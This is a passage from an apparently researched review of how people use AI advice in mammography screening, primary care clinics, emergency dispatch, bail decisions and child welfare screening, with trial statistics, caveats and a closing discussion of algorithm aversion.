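| Medium | 85% | 88% | 91% | Assistance |
| Low | 60% | 80% | 76% | Delegation |

An online fact-checking experiment applied the method. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from automation rather than from showing people the predictions.

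In some settings, it is better to hide the prediction. Amin and colleagues show in their model that if people don't allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, a weak AI can make their decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. A more capable AI can provide enough new information to outweigh the double counting. This is consistent with the finding that radiologists did worse when they saw an AI's uncertain predictions. But fact-checking is not a critical application, and a hospital would have to measure its own doctors' performance at each level of confidence before it automated anything.

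### CoDoC and the limits of past cases

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns when to rely on an existing AI system and when to rely on clinicians. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, but not the image. From these it estimates the range of scores in which the clinicians' decisions are better than the AI's, and it refers new cases in that range to the clinicians.

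On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five AI systems tested.

In these retrospective tests, researchers took decisions that clinicians had already made and calculated what would have happened under the rule. The calculation assumes that a radiologist who receives only the deferred mammograms would read them as she did when they were mixed in with all the others. It also misses some outcomes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) points out that when only the AI finds an old mammogram suspicious, nobody had called the woman back for further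 tests, so researchers often can't tell whether the AI was right. To find out, researchers have to use the system on new patients.

### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI system could select the mammograms that needed a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

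The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to turn on only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to call back any woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

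At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. They often disagreed with the AI and called back only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group.

| | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
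| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and 44% fewer readings. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had found a smaller difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the AI over time.

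Screening detects some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher, and it narrowly met this standard.

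Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did have fewer missed cancers with AI support (82 women, compared with 93 without it), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). There is good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and only weak evidence that it is better.

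The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. Most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next round, and finding them earlier may help, while others might never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, 53 of them were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts. Results from the next screening round would show more clearly how many of the extra cancers mattered.

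Random assignment makes this a strong comparison between two complete procedures, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the number of readers, because all three differed between the groups. Taking a second reader away from nine mammograms in ten wouldn't by itself reveal more cancers, so the scores or marks must have helped. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This deliberately uses people's tendency to follow advice, and works only as long as the scores are good.

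The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The procedure did better than two radiologists, but the trial can't show whether it did better than the AI would have by itself, and synergy requires both. The trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, in a country that calls back unusually few women.

### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so PRAIM, unlike MASAI, did not test removing a reader.

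For radiologists who used its software, the AI tagged as normal the 56.7% of mammograms it rated very unlikely to show cancer. It also provided a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist read one of these and found nothing, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the alert. The AI gave no advice on the remaining 42% or so. An earlier retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues had found that letting an AI decide the cases it was confident were normal or suspicious, and leaving the rest to radiologists, was more accurate than either alone. In PRAIM, the radiologists made the decision in every case.

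Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Slightly fewer women in the AI group had to come back for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

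The results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the other software could zoom in on all four images at once. This put more of the suspicious mammograms into the comparison group. The researchers learned of the habit during the study and had to change their planned analysis. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer (6.4 and 6.0), and the AI group had more women called back, not fewer (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4).

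Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data so that the two groups had similar readers and similar AI predictions. To check the method, they analysed a placebo, which was a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found an effect of 0.8%. They conclude that no bias remains, but the confidence interval for the placebo runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the main result is possible. The study shows that AI can work in ordinary practice with many radiologists and machines, but MASAI is better evidence that the AI caused the improvement.

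The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have found some of them. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI.

### Could the AI clear mammograms alone?

The PRAIM study also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 of these would have gone undetected. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer women called back and 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

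The calculation probably makes clearing by AI look somewhat safer than it is. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36, but they found 20. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. If so, they would have found more than 20 cancers with full attention. Any cancers that everyone missed would appear only in later follow-up.

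The time saved is also less than 56.7%, because mammograms tagged as normal are quicker to read. They took 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the others, so leaving them out would save about 43% of the reading time.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, comes closer to testing the AI as an independent reader. The AI and two radiologists assessed the same mammograms, so researchers could compare different combinations of readers. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the AI alone was about as good as two radiologists. But the AI was alone only in the first reading, because radiologists discussed any mammogram it flagged before anyone called the woman back.

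A much larger British trial is more cautious. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to include nearly 700,000 women and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan, so the trial can support or undermine the Swedish approach but can't show whether AI can safely clear mammograms that nobody reads.

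### Where deferral can fail

Every rule of this kind depends on the model's estimate of its own chance of error. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it estimates a 6% chance of error, it is wrong 6% of the time. If it is wrong in 15% of them instead, the 10% threshold still leaves these cases to the model, with an expected loss of 15 per case compared with 10 for the doctor. The hospital may not notice, because nobody reviews the cases left to the model.

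Doctors could check a random sample, but serious errors may be too rare for this to reveal much. At the rates in PRAIM, doctors reading 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal would find only one or two cancers.

A model can also lose calibration when it is used on a different group of patients. For example, a model calibrated on women who attend regular screening may be overconfident about women with symptoms. Prediction sets have the same weakness, since their guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those used for calibration.

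A software update can change the division of cases even when the patients stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. This improvement also changes which women get a second reader under MASAI's rule, so the trial's results don't automatically apply to the new version. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, so more than half of them would still not have triggered a second reading.

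Learning to defer also needs data on the individual expert. Suppose a hospital has 200 of a doctor's past decisions with known outcomes, and 20 of them concern blurred images. If she was wrong about six, her observed error rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. In the earlier example, the hospital should give her these images only if her error rate is below 23%, and 20 cases are too few to tell whether it is. Pooling data from all the doctors gives a more precise estimate, but it describes the average doctor, so the rule may send cases to a doctor who is worse than average at that kind of case.

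Deferral can also change how well people perform. If the AI had cleared the mammograms tagged as normal in PRAIM, the rate of detected cancer among the women left for the radiologists would have risen from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. This might help, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. But radiologists would also spend the whole day on difficult images, and trainees would have fewer normal mammograms from which to learn what normal looks like. The 8% error rate in the cost calculation could therefore rise or fall, so the hospital would have to measure it again after introducing the rule.

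Even a rule that improves decisions may not last, because people judge errors differently when a machine caused them. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, work through an invented example in which AI raises radiologists' sensitivity from 72.5% to 80% and their specificity from 77.5% to 80%. If only the medical results count, the value to the clinic rises from 0.18 to 0.40. They then assume that a review will trace 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it, and that each traced miss brings heavy blame. Under these assumptions the value with AI falls to 0.15, so the clinic is better off without the AI, even though its patients would be better off with it.

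The result depends on the numbers chosen, but the problem is realistic and would probably be greater where an AI clears cases alone. The AI is clearly responsible for a missed cancer if nobody else has read the mammogram, whereas it is hard to say whether the AI caused the miss when a radiologist has also read it. A few misses clearly caused by the AI could end a programme that finds more cancers overall.

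## Results in hospitals, courts and other critical services

In the Swedish mammography trial, an AI's score determined how many radiologists read each image. Most critical services use decision support more cautiously, leaving every decision to a professional who can follow or ignore the warning or score she is given. In studies with real patients, emergency callers, defendants and families, this advice has often changed decisions less than its developers hoped.

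### Written cases and Kenyan clinics

The trial described earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used written cases. GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians who could consult it, and 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points for the second difference, so its size is very uncertain.

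In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat the patients in five written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their usual resources. One possible reason for the better result is that a physician can add a suggested next step to her plan, but to accept a suggested diagnosis she has to give up the one she already has in mind.

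Unlike those two trials, two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, involved patients. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes as they fill in the electronic record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

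*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compares clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

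| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are useful reductions, but the raters saw only the written record. If a clinician asks about allergies and doesn't write down the answer, a rater may count an error. An alert that makes her write it down removes that error without changing the patient's care. History-taking improved most, which fits this explanation, although the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance.

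In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors. Nobody tested the model alone, which would have been difficult because it relies on a clinician to examine the patient and write the notes.

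### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

At first, the clinicians with access to AI Consult mostly ignored it. Penda ran the tool invisibly for the group without access, so it could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Early in the study, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most of them good.

Some of the reasons were practical. The tool had become slow, so its advice arrived too late until engineers cut the delay to about three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. An earlier design had checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

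Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. In the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. The 13% reduction in the table was measured after the coaching began. The model was the same throughout, but the engineers were still improving the software and prompts during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

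The clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall in the other group. The clinicians may also have learned which phrases in the notes avoid an alert. The result is more encouraging than that of the Polish colonoscopy study, but it doesn't show what clinicians would do after losing the tool.

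### The randomised follow-up

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a trial in the same network that measured patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel decided which patients had treatment failure.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
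|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. There was good reason to adjust, because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. Still, the apparent benefit depends on the statistical model.

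Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected. With a 2% failure rate and about 4,650 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in failures only if the reduction is larger than about a third. Because each clinician treated many patients, the reduction would have to be larger still. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

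As in the first study, the clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, and the experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the tool did not significantly change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so if some clinicians in the comparison group had used the tool before and kept the habits they learned from it, the trial would underestimate its effect. The researchers also added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial may show its effect without much of the encouragement that had seemed to matter earlier.

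The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the other 40. The clinicians followed 195 completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in at most 232 of these, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484. Acting on only part of a sound warning was therefore probably a more common mistake than rejecting it, which a study that recorded only acceptance or rejection would not have shown.

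### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In Copenhagen, a machine learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability of a cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the model's alerts helped. Each time the model flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly either showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it.

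The main analysis included 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 7 percentage points for the difference in recognition, so the alerts may have helped somewhat. The researchers had planned to detect a ten-point improvement, based on an earlier comparison of the model with dispatchers. But dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so perfect recognition would have raised the rate by only 9.5 points.

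The dispatchers did so well partly because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier to recognise. Across all 169,049 calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the model 85.0%. The model also raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest.

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Dispatchers who saw the alerts would soon have learned that about four in five were false, so they had good reason to wait for more evidence.

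Whether she should have waited depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have caught 54 cardiac arrests that they missed. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 calls that didn't need one, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught. That would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Since missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal, a city with spare ambulances might accept the extra dispatches.

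The alert could instead have prompted the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient was breathing normally before sending an ambulance, which takes a few seconds and doesn't tie up an ambulance. The trial didn't test this, because its protocol required dispatchers who accepted an alert to send the full response immediately.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In Copenhagen, a registry recorded which callers had reported a real cardiac arrest. Judging bail decisions is harder, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 arrested people, releases 700 and requires cash bail from the other 300. If police rearrest 140 of the 700, those mistakes are easy to count. But nobody knows how many of the 300 would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail, so an algorithm that would have released 50 of them might have been right about all 50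 or none.

Rearrest outcomes are known only for people the judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can also affect training, because a model trained only on released people has no data on what the others would have done. Comparing the rearrest rates of people the judge released with those of people the algorithm would have released doesn't solve the problem, because the judge detained some of the second group and their outcomes are missing.

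*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can solve part of the problem. Suppose judges handle 2,000 cases and see a risk score in 1,000 of them, chosen at random.

| | Released and rearrested | Released and not rearrested | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 140 | 560 | 300 |
| With the score | 140 | 580 | 280 |

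Let N be the number of people in each group whom police would rearrest if the judge released everyone. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. In the group without the score, 1,000 − N people would not have been rearrested if released. The judges released 560 of them, so the other 440 − N received bail unnecessarily. With the score, 420 − N did. The difference is 20 whatever the value of N, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions without leading to any more rearrests.

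This method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so defendants must not learn whether the judge saw it. It also can't show exactly how well the score alone would perform, because the judge makes every decision in the trial. When the judge requires bail but the score recommended release without it, researchers can't observe how the defendant would have behaved if released without bail. They can calculate only the best and worst possible results, and the range is narrower when the judge's decisions usually match the score's recommendations.

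### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The assessment uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the ratings into a recommendation.

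Receiving the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The score alone made significantly more errors than the judge when the outcome was missing a court date or committing a violent crime, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. In this trial, the judge with the score outperformed the score alone but not the judge without it, so the combination achieved neither augmentation nor synergy.

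These comparisons depend on how much each kind of mistake matters. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, suggests that the recommendations were too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. A county that does might prefer the score's stricter recommendations.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often judges in each state departed from the recommendation. "Release" means the judge did not require cash bail, though the person could still stay in jail for another reason.

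| | Wisconsin, judge without score | Wisconsin, judge with score | Utah, judge without score | Utah, judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge required bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Tool did not recommend release, judge released | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

When judges disagreed with the tool, the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than it was, while the Utah judges were much harsher. If judges had departed from the recommendations mainly because of what they knew about individual defendants, there would probably be more departures in both directions. The one-sided pattern suggests they were mostly applying a different standard for how much risk to accept. A county can discuss that standard openly and build it into the rules that produce recommendations, instead of leaving each judge to correct the recommendations case by case.

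The Utah judges may also have had useful private information. They decided without a hearing, using the charges, a police officer's account of the arrest and any criminal records they looked up. Among people whom the tool would have released and whose judge hadn't seen the score, 14.0% of those given bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. The judges seem to have picked out somewhat riskier people. But bail may also have changed the rearrest rate, since people in jail can't commit crimes outside and may lose their jobs. The raw figures can't separate the effects of bail from the judges' selection.

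Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score estimates what would happen if the judge released someone, but the judge needs to know how bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released. Bail would reduce the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 30% for the other. Both would get the same risk score, but requiring bail from the second would burden him without protecting anyone. Even a judge who followed a perfectly accurate risk score could therefore make poor decisions.

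### When judges override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendations. To deal with selective labels, they relied on the fact that courts often assign cases to lenient or strict judges almost at random. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. If a court could identify those better judges, it would have a reason to let them override the algorithm more often than their colleagues.

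Overrides can also introduce unfairness. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky. After the state's courts began using a risk tool, the gap in jailing between black and white defendants grew. Judges followed the tool more often in whiter counties, and they overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants. Giving two people the same rating therefore doesn't ensure that they receive the same decision.

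The literature review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Wisconsin, this was partly because about 70% of the recommendations matched what the judge had already decided before seeing them. Judges in Utah disagreed with the recommendations far more often, but kept most of their own decisions.

### A faulty score on a child welfare hotline

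When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, a model has given workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, based on records such as earlier welfare cases, arrests and use of public services. When the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is in the highest range, the system labels an investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that label.

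After the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had been feeding wrong values into the model, often zeros in place of real information. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study real decisions based on incorrect advice, a situation researchers could hardly create on purpose in child welfare. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, and later recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen.

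Workers paid attention to the model. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. The share across all reports stayed at about 45%, probably because the number of investigators limited it.

However, the workers seem to have recognised families who needed help even when the score understated the danger. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the other reports in that range. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the rest.

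Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some of them from objecting. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences. People evidently don't catch both kinds of error equally well, and the kind they miss may depend on which mistake they fear more.

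The workers could have produced the observed pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. The caller's account and the family's records gave them reasons to worry about many of the same families that the correct score would have flagged, so they only had to give that evidence some weight. Weighing this evidence still protects families from software errors, but it may work less well when the person relies mostly on the score.

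De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why human judgement worked here. Workers could still look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs weren't. They had also learned the job before they had the model, so they knew how to assess a family without it. A new worker who has always had a score might not develop that skill.

The study doesn't establish whether the workers made better decisions than a correctly functioning model would have. Even the correct score is only a prediction, and selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody investigated the families in reports that workers dismissed. The study does show a danger of full automation, because a system that selected only high-scoring cases for investigation would have missed many of the families whose scores were mistakenly low.

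### Time, information and feedback

These services differ in three ways that could affect how well people use advice.

| Setting | Time available | What the person knows beyond the model's inputs | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen emergency calls | About two minutes | Perhaps the caller's tone and background sounds | The ambulance crew finds the patient in cardiac arrest |
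| Penda clinics | About 11 minutes per visit | What the clinician sees but doesn't write down | The patient fails to recover and returns or answers a follow-up call |
| Bail decisions in Utah | Long enough to read a short file | The police account and details of the charges | Police rearrest a person the judge released |
| Allegheny hotline | Long enough to check the records | The caller's account and correct records | An investigation finds no problem, or someone reports the family again |

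Time pressure might explain why dispatchers didn't check the model's alerts. The alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers would usually recognise a cardiac arrest themselves, so even good advice couldn't save much time. The Allegheny workers could look up a family's history before deciding. But more time isn't enough, since the Utah judges had no caller waiting and still rejected most recommendations to release.

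Private information fits the results somewhat better. The Allegheny workers had a second source of evidence that the software fault hadn't affected, and they corrected many of the scores that were too low. The Copenhagen dispatchers heard the same conversation that the model analysed, so they had less to add. The bail judges also had information that the score didn't use, but the Wisconsin judge already used it when deciding without the score, which may be why seeing the recommendation made so little difference.

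People in most of these settings get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge who requires bail from a harmless person never learns of the mistake, while a released person's new crime may become public. That gives judges a reason to be too strict, and experience won't correct it. A call worker can miss the opposite mistake, being too lenient, because she may never hear again about a family after dismissing a report. Radiologists in screening programmes get better feedback on the women they call back, because further tests show whether the suspicion was right.

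Only Penda changed the feedback while keeping the same model, patients and clinicians. It told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved, and they began to resolve more of them. This feedback tracked whether clinicians followed the tool, not whether patients recovered. That was reasonable because experts considered more than 90% of the red alerts they reviewed safe and appropriate. In Copenhagen, more than four in five of the model's alerts were false, so rewarding staff for following every alert would have sent hundreds of ambulances to people who didn't need a full cardiac arrest response.

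## Whether involvement makes people accept a system

The third premise in the case for involving people is that involvement makes them more willing to accept a system. Acceptance matters because even a good tool can't improve decisions if people ignore it, as clinicians in the Kenyan study mostly did at first. But "acceptance" covers several attitudes and behaviours, and involvement can raise one while lowering another.

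### Several kinds of acceptance

Acceptance is willingness to use a system or to be subject to its decisions, but researchers often measure something related instead. The table shows what each measure would mean for the model that estimates which emergency patients need a bed.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Intention to use | A doctor says in a survey that she would consult the model |
| Actual use | She looks at its predictions during her shifts |
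| Trust | She believes that its predictions are usually right |
| Reliance | Her decisions follow its predictions |
| Perceived legitimacy | A patient whom she sends home thinks the hospital decided in a proper way |

A doctor may trust the model but not use it because it takes too long to load. She may rely on it without trusting it, for instance if overriding it requires a supervisor's approval. A patient can think a decision was wrong but that the hospital made it properly.

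Acceptance can also differ between the professionals who use a system, the people affected by the decisions and the wider public. Most proposals for human involvement give the professionals a role. If doctors like a system better because they can adjust its output, that doesn't show that patients will accept it, since patients have no more control than before.

For professionals, the standard theory is Fred Davis's technology acceptance model from the 1980s. It predicts that people who find a system useful and easy to use will intend to use it, and that this intention leads to actual use. Some earlier cases fit this well. The Kenyan clinicians' tool was at first too slow to be useful, and some German radiologists switched to other software partly because it let them zoom in on four images at once. In this theory, involvement helps only if it makes the system seem more useful or easier to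 use, and having to correct a model's errors could do the opposite.

Usefulness and ease of use may also matter less as systems become more independent. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering over 119,000 people, argues that people now have to accept AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make some decisions by itself.

### After people see an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people would use a statistical model that forecast better than they did. Participants in five studies forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their degree. Before the forecasts that counted, each participant saw how well the model performed, how well they performed themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's (their own in four studies, someone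 else's in the fifth).

The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the task about students and 90–97% larger in an easier task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had seen both the model's and the person's forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model do better.

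The first study's confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest why.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and its forecasts of a student's rank were off by 23 percentile points on average. But participants who saw both the model's results and their own were off by almost 27 points, and their confidence in their own forecasts hardly fell. They ended up about equally confident in the two, and most people who were equally confident chose the human forecasts.

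This tendency to avoid an algorithm that outperforms people is called algorithm aversion. The experiments are good evidence that seeing errors can cause it, but participants had to use the algorithm for every case or not at all. A doctor can usually follow a model for one patient and ignore it for the next, so her aversion might be weaker or show up only in certain cases.

### Aversion or appreciation?

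Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. They also point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although the experiments tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Their finding is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model.

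The studies also make different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared two sources of advice, while most of Dietvorst's participants chose between a model and themselves. Someone may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both.

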